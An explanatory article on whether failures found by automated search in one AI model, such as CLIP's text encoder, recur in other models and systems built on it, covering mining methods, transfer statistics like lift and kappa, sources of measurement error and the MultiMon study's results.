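# Do automatically discovered AI failures transfer across models and system types?

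## What does it mean for a mined failure to transfer?

Automated failure discovery uses software to search for inputs that an AI model handles wrongly. The software can test hundreds of thousands of inputs, whereas a human tester tries the mistakes that come to mind. It can then sort the inputs that go wrong (individual failures) into failure categories, described in words such as "ignores negation". An input found this way is a mined failure, and the model searched is the source model. A mined failure transfers if another model or system, the target model, also fails on it.

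Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, ran such a search on CLIP, a widely reused model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers. One of the prompts it produced was "a wind turbine at rest". When they gave this prompt to VideoFusion, a video generator, they got a video of a turning turbine. CLIP doesn't make videos, and the search had never run VideoFusion. A fault in CLIP might still show up in VideoFusion because people build these systems largely out of each other's parts.

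### The parts that systems share

An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a network computes from an input. The network that does this is an encoder. One can think of the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and a good encoder gives inputs with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

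cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained the two together in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, using 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. The encoders embed every image and text in a batch, and each image is compared with each text. Training raises the similarities of the 32,768 real pairs and lowers those of the other billion or so. The encoders only have to match whole captions to images, not reproduce the captions, which makes training much more efficient. This is arguably also a source of the problem, because few captions in a random batch will differ only in "at rest" against "in motion",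 so recognizing the turbine is usually enough to find the right caption.

A text-to-image generator consists of two networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, and an image model turns those into a picture. The image model is usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In the design behind Stable Diffusion, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the image model uses the text embeddings through cross-attention, which weighs how relevant each part of the prompt is to each part of the picture.

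The people who build the generator usually take an existing text encoder and keep its weights frozen while they train the image model. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as common to the whole line of systems from Stable Diffusion to FLUX.2. So if the encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embeddings, the image model receives nearly the same input for both.

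Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly used CLIP's text encoder, and later ones moved to T5, a language model trained only on text. Many recent generators combine several encoders, according to *i1* (2026), and FLUX.2 uses a large language model. CLIP also remains in some newer systems, such as the video generator in *HunyuanVideo* (2024), which encodes its prompt with a multimodal language model and adds CLIP's text features as a summary of the whole prompt.

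Video generators also inherit parts from image generators. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report*, started from Stable Diffusion and added layers that deal with time. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VideoFusion*, connected captions to video through CLIP's image space. They trained the video-producing networks to work from CLIP's embedding of a video's central frame, and another network, the prior, to produce such an embedding from a caption.

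Multimodal language models, which take in images and answer in text, need an image encoder instead. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors Z. A connector, in this case a single matrix W, converts them into H = WZ, vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes H as if it were text. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained W and the language model together. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so LLaVA processes every image with the weights that OpenAI trained in 2021.

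Multimodal language models still normally use a separate image encoder. *Where to Connect?* (2026) lists the typical ones as CLIP and SigLIP, an encoder pair trained on a similar matching task. Gemma-4 12B and Inkling are recent exceptions that feed patches of pixels almost directly to the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the early layers of Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small learn to act as an encoder. Such models are useful test cases because any failure they share with CLIP can't have come from a reused CLIP encoder.

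### Mining by erroneous agreement

Tong and colleagues mine an image generator for failures without producing pictures to check. If two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, that output is wrong for at least one of them, even if we don't know which. They call this erroneous agreement. The generator works from embeddings, so two nearly identical embeddings can stand in for two nearly identical outputs.

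The search must also judge, without a human reader, whether the two inputs differ in meaning. It uses a reference encoder, trained separately and in a different way, and keeps the pairs that the tested encoder places close together but the reference encoder places well apart.

Suppose CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" a similarity of 0.95, and the reference encoder gives them 0.60. The search keeps this pair. If CLIP gives "a nice house" and "a lovely house" 0.95 and the reference encoder gives them 0.92, the search drops the pair because both encoders correctly treat the phrases as near-synonyms. These values are invented, but 0.95 is realistic for CLIP. Tong and colleagues report that average for the pairs their system wrote to differ in a quantifier.

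The same comparison works on images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used it to collect CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different photographs that CLIP's image encoder represents almost identically. The reference was DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) mined image pairs with the same two encoders. In both projects, people then turned the pairs into tests by writing questions about the images by hand, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

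All this takes little compute. The encoder needs one quick pass per caption, and comparing two embeddings then takes a little arithmetic. By contrast, some of the generators that Tong and colleagues tried needed over a minute per output. One of their two text collections held 616,767 captions. At a minute each, a single machine would take about fourteen months to produce an output for every caption, and someone would then have to look at the outputs.

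The drawback is that the search mostly finds leads rather than proven failures. One reason is that the reference encoder may be responding to something else. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of captions about a small bird on a branch that a text encoder scores at 0.97, while an image encoder scores the two photographs at −0.06. Neither encoder is wrong, because the captions mean about the same thing and the photographs look different. Two text encoders should disagree less than a text encoder and an image encoder, but they can also disagree without either being wrong.

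A failure found in an encoder may also not carry over to the system built around it. A similarity of 0.95 still leaves a small difference between two embeddings, and Tong and colleagues note that a downstream model could in principle use it. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tests pairs of images that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both images in a pair to their captions 1.9% of the time, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen image encoder, succeeded 93.2% of the time. Part of the reason is that LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each patch of the image, whereas CLIP's own matching uses a single summary vector. A shared encoder therefore makes transfer plausible, but confirming it requires testing the target system.

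### Inputs, descriptions and searches

"The failures transfer" can mean several things, and they come apart in practice.

The simplest test is replay, which means giving the target model the same inputs that the search mined on the source model. The transfer rate is the share of those inputs that the target gets wrong. Replay only requires sending inputs to the target, so it works on closed systems. Tong and colleagues replayed their CLIP-mined prompts on DALL-E 3, whose text encoder OpenAI kept private, and about seven in ten still failed.

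One can instead test whether the category of failure transfers. A language model writes new inputs to match a description of the failure, such as "ignores quantifiers", and the target is tested on those. This is closer to what most people want to know, since they care more about the category than about any particular input. But the result depends on which model writes the inputs. Given the same description of a failure with homonyms, GPT-4 wrote pairs of which 1.2% scored as failures on CLIP, compared with 51.1% of Claude's pairs.

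Re-mining is the most extensive test because it repeats the entire search on the target and compares the resulting categories with the source's, so it can also find failures that the source model never had. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) presents a tool that could be used for this, in which one model learns by trial and reward to ask questions that any chosen target gets wrong. The lists need careful comparison, since categories with the same name can describe different failures. When Tong and colleagues re-mined on T5, they found "temporal differences", as they had for CLIP, but counted it as unique to T5. That seems right, because the CLIP category is about past, present and future, while the T5 one is about sunrise and midnight.

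Replay and re-mining can give very different results. In a hypothetical case, a search on encoder A returns 100 negation failures, all of the form "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds". A generator built on encoder B gets only 12 of them wrong, so the transfer rate is 12%. Running the search on B itself returns hundreds of pairs like "a man who likes cats" and "a man who doesn't like cats", because B has learned the word "without" but still fails on other negation. The failure category transferred even though 88 of the 100 inputs did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the 12% transfer rate that B has mostly solved negation.

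An input can also transfer without its category. For example, a target might fail on "a shelf with few books" because it is bad at drawing shelves.

### Where a failure can transfer to

The target can differ from the source in architecture. For instance, one image generator might encode prompts with CLIP and the other with T5. If the same failure occurs in both, a shared encoder can't be the cause, but similar training data might be. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes errors in counting, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects as still prevalent, even as language models replace the older text encoders. This finding is about categories of error, so it doesn't establish whether a particular prompt that failed on an older model still fails.

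The target can also be a larger or later model of the same general kind, such as Stable Diffusion XL for a failure found in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This tests whether the failure persists through ordinary model improvements.

The target can also be a different type of system, as in the turbine example, and then what counts as a failure may change. A turbine at rest and a turbine in motion can look identical in a still picture, so an image generator that treats the two prompts as the same may make no visible error. The flaw becomes visible only when the output has to show motion.

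Real comparisons tend to mix these. DALL-E 3 was newer than the systems on which Tong and colleagues first tried their prompts, and it also used a different text encoder, so a prompt that stopped failing there could have stopped for either reason. Even holding the encoder fixed doesn't isolate its effect. Spingarn and colleagues replaced the text embeddings in three generators with stripped-down ones that carried only each word's meaning and position, and the images were about as good as before. Much of the sentence's interpretation evidently happens in the image model, which differs from one generator to the next.

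Whether mined failures transfer affects whether a test suite is worth keeping. If they do, a developer can search one open encoder that takes little compute to search and have tests for many systems, including closed ones that outsiders can't search in the same way. Transfer would also make repairs harder because, as Tong and colleagues point out, most of the models built on CLIP would need retraining on the new embeddings even after CLIP was fixed. If mined failures don't transfer, developers can learn little from the suite about any model except the one it came from. A new model could pass simply because it fails on different inputs, so its developers would have to run a new search for every release.

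## How is transfer measured, and what can distort the measurement?

Written as a probability, the transfer rate is

transfer rate = P(target fails | source failed),

where the bar means "given that". Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, use it in this form. Their software searches billions of web images for ones in which a multimodal language model reports an object that isn't there, and they replay those images on other models.

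A transfer rate means little without the target's failure rate on comparable unmined inputs. A target that fails on half of all inputs will fail on about half of the mined ones, even if it has nothing in common with the source. In the object test, a model that answers "yes" to every question has a transfer rate of 100%. Augustin and colleagues looked for this bias by also asking about images that do contain the object. They compared three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model. The version with the highest transfer rate also said "yes" most often when the object was present (87% of the time, against 83% and 81%), so part of its higher transfer rate may come from a tendency to say "yes". A fuller check would also measure how often each target wrongly says "yes" on ordinary images without the object.

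### Lift and kappa

Lift is the transfer rate divided by the target's ordinary failure rate:

lift = P(target fails | source failed) / P(target fails)

Suppose we run both models on the same 100 inputs. The source fails on 20, the target on 10, and both fail on 6.

| | Target right | Target wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Source wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

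The target fails on 6 of the source's 20 failures, so the transfer rate is 30%. It fails on 10% of all inputs, so if the two models' errors were unrelated, we would expect it to fail on only 2 of those 20. The lift is 6/2, or 3.

The 10% baseline includes the inputs that the source failed on. The target fails on 4 (5%) of the 80 inputs that the source got right, and with that baseline the ratio is 6. Either ratio is legitimate, but researchers have to say which one they report.

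Lift is the same in both directions because it equals P(both fail) / [P(source fails) × P(target fails)], but the transfer rate can change with direction. If we had mined the target and replayed its 10 failures on the source, 6 would have transferred, a rate of 60%. Very unequal transfer rates between two models may therefore show only that one of them fails more often.

This seems to explain much of a result in *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), which searched for questions about meeting transcripts that AI assistants answered badly. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini also failed on 54% of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed, but GPT-5.2-chat failed on only 17% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. In the searches run on each assistant, GPT-4.1-mini failed on 15.3% of questions and GPT-5.2-chat on 5.2%. Dividing each transfer rate by the retested assistant's failure rate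 gives lifts of about 3.5 and 3.3. The lifts are rough, because each baseline comes from a search that was adapting to that assistant's weaknesses. The benchmark also contains 1,962 questions that the assistants answered well, which could have provided a better baseline, but Khairy and colleagues replayed only the failures.

Another approach is to ask how often the two models are right or wrong together. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. They used Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters:

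kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, here 76% + 6% = 82%. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach, here 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs. The observed agreement of 82% is high mostly because both models are usually right.

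Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two equally accurate models as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. When the models' accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. In the example, kappa would be only 0.62 even if all 10 of the target's failures were among the source's 20.

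Kappa also needs inputs that the source gets right. On the 20 mined failures alone, the source is wrong every time and the target is wrong on 6. Observed and expected agreement are both 30%, so kappa is 0. This happens for any target, so a study that replays only mined failures can't report a meaningful kappa.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) still applies kappa to vision models because raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy", and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it as one of three measures of shared error. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) instead uses phi, the ordinary correlation between two lists of right and wrong results. Phi would be 0.33 in the example.

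All of these count two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. If a picture shows five cups and one model counts three while the other counts seven, the models may have quite different problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that distinguishes between different wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA averages this sum over all questions and then corrects for chance as kappa does. If a system doesn't reveal its probabilities, its chosen option is given a probability of 1.

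### Selection, luck and wording

Some mined failures are chance errors that the source would not repeat on a second try. Suppose an image generator fails 80% of the time on 50 hard prompts and 4% of the time on 1,000 easy ones. One run produces about 40 failures from each group, 80 in all. If the same generator runs those 80 prompts again, it fails on about 32 of the hard ones and one or two of the easy ones, or about 42% of the 80. A target with exactly the same weaknesses would also fail on about 42%. Comparing that with an assumed 100% failure rate for the source would wrongly suggest that most of the problem hadn't transferred.

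The meeting study appears to make this assumption. GPT-4.1-mini supplied 523 of the 1,049 failures, GPT-4.1 supplied 349 and GPT-5.2-chat 177. If GPT-4.1-mini fails on all of its own questions and on the reported 53% and 54% of the other two groups, its overall failure rate is 77%. Khairy and colleagues report 76.4%, and the same calculation also comes close to their figures for the other two assistants, so they probably carried over each assistant's original failures without running it again. The set is also a poor basis for ranking the three, since half the questions are there because GPT-4.1-mini got them wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raised the same concern about language benchmarks filtered with a chosen model.

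Researchers may add a second round of selection by replaying only their most striking examples. If a search finds 200 failures and they replay the ten most absurd, eight might fail on the target, whereas only 30% of a random sample would have. Selection can be justified, as when Augustin and colleagues wanted a hard test and built a benchmark from images that had already fooled two further models. But a new model's failure rate on that benchmark is a poor estimate of how often mined images transfer overall.

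Randomness also affects scores, particularly for image generators, which produce a different picture each time. If a generator gets a prompt wrong half the time and testers make four pictures, the prompt fails 94% of the time when one wrong picture is enough to count as a failure, but only 6% of the time when all four must be wrong. A source scored under one rule can't be meaningfully compared with a target scored under the other. Language models vary less on short answers, but when *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) repeated calls to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the randomness setting at zero where possible, 2.3% to 4.7% of its starting inputs still gave changing outputs.

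Small changes to the prompt can have larger effects. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, mined pairs of yes/no questions on which the open model Qwen3-VL-8B got at least one wrong. The mining prompt asked for a one-word answer. When they instead asked the model to answer from what was visible in the image, it got 10% of the held-out failures right with no retraining. In most of those cases, the wrong answer had been only slightly ahead. Augustin and colleagues found a much bigger drop in failures for PaliGemma, one of their source models. They had mined images by asking "Can you see" the object. When they asked whether the object "is in the image", wording close to PaliGemma's training questions, it failed on only 31% of its own mined images. A target model tested with a different question from the source model could look resistant because of the wording alone.

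Two models' failures can also have the same label but differ in kind, as CLIP's and T5's did with "temporal differences", and broad labels make this more likely. If one model miscounts large groups and another miscounts overlapping objects, they share a failure under the label "counting" but not under narrower labels. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* compares models by their failure rates on named skills, and calls a skill universally hard if even the best model fails at it often. This is a reasonable way to find widespread problems, but a broad enough skill will look universally hard even when each model fails on different questions within it. Running the same inputs on both models and computing kappa within the category would show whether they tend to fail on the same questions.

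### Wrong answer keys and faulty judges

A wrong reference answer is probably the most misleading distortion, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the failure appears to transfer perfectly.

Errors in the answer key distort the results much more when failures are mined than in an ordinary test. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the source makes real mistakes on 50 others, the search returns 100 failures, half of them false. A target that answers all 1,000 questions correctly is still marked wrong on the 50 with a wrong key, which gives a transfer rate of 50%, a lift of 10 and a kappa of 0.64. Lift and kappa correct for the target's general failure rate, but not for key errors that count against both models. A better source makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its recorded failures are false.

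Wrong labels can also inflate transfer rates in real data. When Qi and Wang checked 100 of their mined failures by hand, they found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. A target model that made no errors would still have disagreed with the 37 wrong labels, so its measured transfer rate on that sample would have been at least 37%. They also had three AI models answer the questions without seeing the stored labels. A majority agreed with the label for 88.7% of the pairs on which Qwen3-VL was scored right, but for only 45.6% of those on which it was scored wrong.

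POPE, a popular test of whether models report absent objects, has the same weakness. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled its images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, and that others were ambiguous. Wrong labels can account for a much larger share of apparent failures. *SpecLook* (2026) rescored 234 answers that were wrong according to POPE's original labels. With the new labels, 137 were right and 41 belonged to questions that Neuhaus and Hein had dropped as ambiguous, which left 56 real errors.

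Augustin and colleagues got fewer false failures by using a cautious object detector to discard images that might contain the object. When people checked 3,800 mined images, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Automated search can therefore limit false failures, but someone has to check a sample to know how common they are.

When an AI judge does the scoring, its errors can push the measured transfer rate up or down. A judge that marks 5% of good answers wrong at random will rarely repeat the mistake on the same input, so its false failures make transfer look too low. If a judge consistently misreads a particular transcript, it will mark every correct answer about that transcript wrong, which makes transfer look too high. A judge may also miss errors that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues compared nine language models as judges and found that the judges gave higher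 scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If the source, target and judge all make the same error, the failure may go undetected.

### How many inputs are enough?

Many transfer experiments are small because someone has to look at the outputs. Suppose 19 of 27 replayed prompts fail, or 70%, which is about the rate Tong and colleagues reported for DALL-E 3. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

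[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of inputs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 of 27 it runs from about 52% to 84%. The same rate on 270 prompts would give roughly 65% to 75%. The 6 out of 20 in the worked example gives 15% to 52%, which a target with an ordinary failure rate of 20% would fit comfortably.

Estimating kappa takes even more data: in the worked example, its interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 inputs per model, ideally chosen so that the models get about 75% of them right. When they added intervals to two well-known comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

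These calculations also assume that the inputs are independent. Twenty-seven prompts that all follow the pattern "a shelf with few books" are closer to one observation than to 27. Duan and colleagues account for this by grouping all variants made from one photograph when they compute intervals.

### Designing a sound test

In a good test, researchers set aside some of the mined inputs. They can use the rest to name the categories, choose the prompt format and decide what counts as a failure, then measure transfer on the held-out inputs. Testing a claim about a category requires newly written inputs. For example, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen types of problem, and kept a type if the model failed on at least two of three trial items. It then generated new items for the evaluation and finalized them before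 any model had seen them.

Each mined input also needs a control, an input of similar subject, length and wording that the source got right. For "a shelf with few books", the control might be "a shelf with blue books". A target that gets both wrong probably has trouble with shelves in general. Wording needs particular care because mined inputs can have peculiarities that are hard to notice. Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on the text of their mined questions, without the images, and these classifiers answered both questions correctly in 73.2% of held-out pairs. Controls without the same verbal patterns might differ from the mined questions in more ways than the failure being tested. Duan and colleagues build controls into each test. They change both an image and its accompanying text, and attribute a failure to the combination only if the model handles each change alone.

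The source and target should then answer all the inputs several more times, with the same prompt and scoring rule. For the commercial models, Duan and colleagues make five new calls and require at least three wrong answers to count a failure. They apply the same rule to the unaltered starting input, which the model must still get right.

People should check the answers, or at least a random sample of them, without knowing which model produced an output or whether the input was mined. It helps if they decide the correct answer before seeing the output. Duan and colleagues had two graduate students do this independently for each sampled input, and a third resolved disagreements. Their AI judge had already rejected 18.3% of the apparent failures found by their main method, mostly because altering the input had changed the correct answer. The students agreed with about 90% of the failures it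 confirmed, although some of these estimates come from fewer than 40 inputs and have intervals more than 20 percentage points wide.

Suppose such a test uses 200 held-out mined inputs and 200 controls. On the repeat runs, the source fails on 160 of the mined inputs (80%) and 10 of the controls (5%). The target fails on 60 of the mined inputs (30%) and 10 of the controls (5%). The source's failure rate is therefore 75 percentage points higher on mined inputs than on controls, and the target's is 25 points higher, so about a third of the source's repeatable weakness has transferred.

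## Do failures found in CLIP's text encoder recur in image generators built on it?

Failures found in CLIP's text encoder usually recur in image generators built on it, at least in those of 2023. That year, Tong and colleagues built MultiMon, the search that produced the wind-turbine prompt, and tested its prompt pairs on four image generators. The generators got at least one picture wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% of the pairs from a version of MultiMon that ignored CLIP's mistakes. This is good evidence that searching CLIP finds prompts that generators handle badly, but much weaker evidence for another claim in the paper, that the same prompt fails across many systems.

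### How MultiMon finds failures

MultiMon first searches CLIP's text encoder for erroneous agreement, using DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, as the reference encoder. Tong and colleagues ran it on human-written photo captions from MS-COCO and on 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. It starts with every possible pair, about 190 billion in MS-COCO, and drops those with a DistilRoBERTa similarity above 0.7. From the rest, it keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. One pair in the paper is "two girls walking down the street" and "two women walking down the street".

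Tong and colleagues chose the strict limit of 0.7 to keep out near-duplicates, and they acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score higher. The search will therefore tend to miss distinctions that DistilRoBERTa also represents poorly. It found 2.1 million cases of erroneous agreement in MS-COCO alone, so the 150 pairs are a tiny part of its results.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives the 150 pairs and describes the general types of failure in them. It is prompted to make the descriptions specific enough that someone could write new examples from them. Tong and colleagues ran this step three times on each collection and combined the answers, which gave 14 failure categories. Used in place of GPT-4, Claude 1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. The categories also depended on the collection, with "temporal differences" coming only from MS-COCO and "numerical differences" only from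 SNLI.

GPT-4 might have drawn the failure categories from prior knowledge of CLIP, so Tong and colleagues also asked it for categories without showing it any mined pairs. It produced only two of the 14, homonyms and "subtle differences", and few of the examples it then wrote for them worked. Most of the categories evidently came from the mined pairs.

In the third step, GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each category. A new pair succeeds if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. This tests whether the category's description applies to CLIP in general or only to the 150 pairs it came from.

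| Category | How the two prompts differ | Share above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | the same scene with and without a "not" | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "a bowl with many apples" / "a bowl with few apples" | 98.7% |
| Temporal differences | "a couple getting married" / "a couple who are about to get married" | 96.2% |
| Semantic roles | "a spider catching a fly" / "a fly catching a spider" | 91.5% |
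| Absence vs presence | "a forest filled with trees" / "a forest with no trees" | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | "a cat sitting on top of a car" / "a cat sitting underneath a car" | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | "a curious cat" / "a scared cat" | 86.6% |
| Numerical differences | "a man juggling three balls" / "a man juggling five balls" | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | words close in meaning that call for different pictures | 65.9% |
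| Granularity | "a light rain falling on the street" / "a heavy downpour on the street" | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | man or woman, adult or child | 62.2% |
| Action and state | "a waterfall flowing rapidly" / "a waterfall frozen in winter" | 41.5% |
| Attribute differences | "a tall pine tree" / "a short pine tree" | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | words with more than one meaning | 1.2% |

The average pass rate is about 71%. The low rate for homonyms probably reflects poor examples from GPT-4, since Claude's pairs passed far more often. The rate for quantifiers also depends on which model writes the pairs. None of the pairs GPT-3.5 wrote from GPT-4's description passed, while 65.8% of Claude's did. High rates also need caution because the third step doesn't recheck that the two prompts differ in meaning, so near-synonyms can pass simply because their embeddings should be similar.

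### The test on image generators

To test whether the encoder's failures also appear in generated images, Tong and colleagues compared 100 of MultiMon's pairs with 100 baseline pairs. They produced the baseline pairs by the same steps, but started from random pairs of MS-COCO captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses. They included the baseline to rule out the possibility that generators struggle with any prompt that a language model writes this way.

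They assigned each pair at random to one of four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL or Midjourney 5.1. The generator made one image for each prompt. Two of the authors then labelled all 400 images without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. They saw one image at a time next to both prompts and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if either of its images was labelled with the wrong prompt or "neither".

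MultiMon's pairs failed 80% of the time and the baseline pairs 20.5%. These percentages probably cover 200 verdicts per group, because the two authors combined their labels and 100 single verdicts couldn't produce a half-point. With 100 pairs in each group, the 95% intervals are roughly 71% to 87% and 14% to 29%, so chance can't explain the gap.

The 0.88 threshold comes from the same labels. Tong and colleagues found that the share of failing pairs rose fairly steadily with CLIP similarity and jumped at 0.88, where 65% of pairs failed. We would expect this pattern if the embeddings caused the failures. But pairs with very similar embeddings also tend to have very similar wording, and small differences are harder to draw and harder for an annotator to see.

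### What the 80% covers

The share of wrong images can be lower than the share of failed pairs, because one wrong image is enough to make a pair fail. For example, a generator that ignores quantifiers might draw a full shelf for both "a shelf with many books" and "a shelf with few books". The pair fails, but only the second image is wrong. If 80% of pairs fail, between 40% and 80% of the images could be wrong.

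The labelling rule would also usually count a pair as a failure if both prompts call for the same picture, even if both images were fine. An annotator who can't tell which prompt an image came from, and guesses, will get both images right only a quarter of the time. Tong and colleagues judged about 9% of MultiMon's pairs to be visually identical, but this makes little difference to the failure rate. If all nine of those pairs counted as failures, 71 of the other 91 failed, which is 78%. If none of them did, 88% of the others failed.

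A bigger problem is that the baseline pairs were also easier because they described more obviously different pictures. One pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall", whereas MultiMon's prompts often differ by a single word. Without control pairs that differ just as slightly, it's hard to say how much of the gap between 80% and 20.5% comes from CLIP's embeddings and how much from the smaller differences between MultiMon's prompts. Generators with other text encoders also failed on many of these prompts, so CLIP is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

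The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often the same pair fails on all four generators, because each pair was tested on only one. Suppose each generator fails on 80% of pairs. If they all fail on the same pairs, 80% of pairs fail on all four. If each succeeds on a different 20%, at least one generator succeeds on 80% of pairs, and the other 20% fail on all four. If their failures are independent, 0.8⁴, or 41%, fail on all four. The results are consistent with all three cases. Running every pair on every generator would have distinguished them, but would have required labelling 1,600 images instead of 400.

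Tong and colleagues support their claim about shared failures with examples, showing "a shelf with few books" and "a cat lying outside a box" going wrong on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Midjourney 5.1 and the version of DALL-E then available through Bing. They obtained their examples by running pairs through the systems and selecting an incorrect output. With more than a thousand pairs, they could have found prompts that fail on all four generators even if the generators' failures were unrelated. The examples show that such prompts exist, but not how common they are.

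The generators also differ in how closely their encoders are related to CLIP. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses one from OpenCLIP, a separate reimplementation, and Stable Diffusion XL combines one of each. Midjourney hadn't disclosed its design, and Tong and colleagues describe it only as likely to use CLIP. If MultiMon's pairs failed as often on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on 1.5, that would suggest the weakness comes from CLIP's style of training rather than one particular set of weights. But Tong and colleagues tested only about 25 MultiMon pairs per generator and reported only a combined result, so their study can't settle this.

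### What CLIP's summary vector loses

MultiMon infers that CLIP has lost a distinction from the fact that two embeddings are close. A more direct approach is to try to get the caption back. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a T5 language model to reconstruct a caption from the single vector that CLIP produces for it. They trained it on the text of about three million web captions and then tested it on 18,100 new prompts, counting only exact matches. For the larger of the two standard CLIP models they tested, the results included these:

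| Type of prompt | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% |
| "a cat yawning" | 71.6% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 7.8% |
| "two cats" | 3.0% |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0% |

These results agree well with MultiMon's, even though the method behind them uses no reference encoder and no pairs. Negation, number, spatial relations and who does what to whom are hard to recover, and MultiMon's pairs in those categories usually pass its threshold. Single adjectives are easy to recover, and only about a third of MultiMon's attribute pairs pass.

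A failed reconstruction could also come from the decoder. Kamath and colleagues note that the decoder, T5, may write the more likely "a dog chasing a cat" when the caption was "a cat chasing a dog". Exact matching also counts trivial slips as failures. To check that the task was possible, they trained a separate encoder to make its vectors decodable. The decoder recovered 92.9% of captions from that encoder and 28.5% from CLIP. Both averages leave out prompts with counting and negation, so the check is less informative about those two areas, where CLIP did worst. For negation, there is other evidence that the problem lies in the vector. The decoder recovered 58.4% of prompts like "a cat that is not yawning" from a CLIP model whose text encoder had first learned from ordinary text, against 6.8% from a standard CLIP model with vectors of the same size.

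They also checked whether the lost information matters when CLIP matches captions to photographs. They captioned 600 pairs of images, with the two captions in each pair differing by one word, such as "before" and "after". When the decoder got at least one caption wrong, CLIP failed to pick the right image for both captions 96% of the time. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. So CLIP almost always fails when the text vector lacks the information, and often fails even when the vector contains it.

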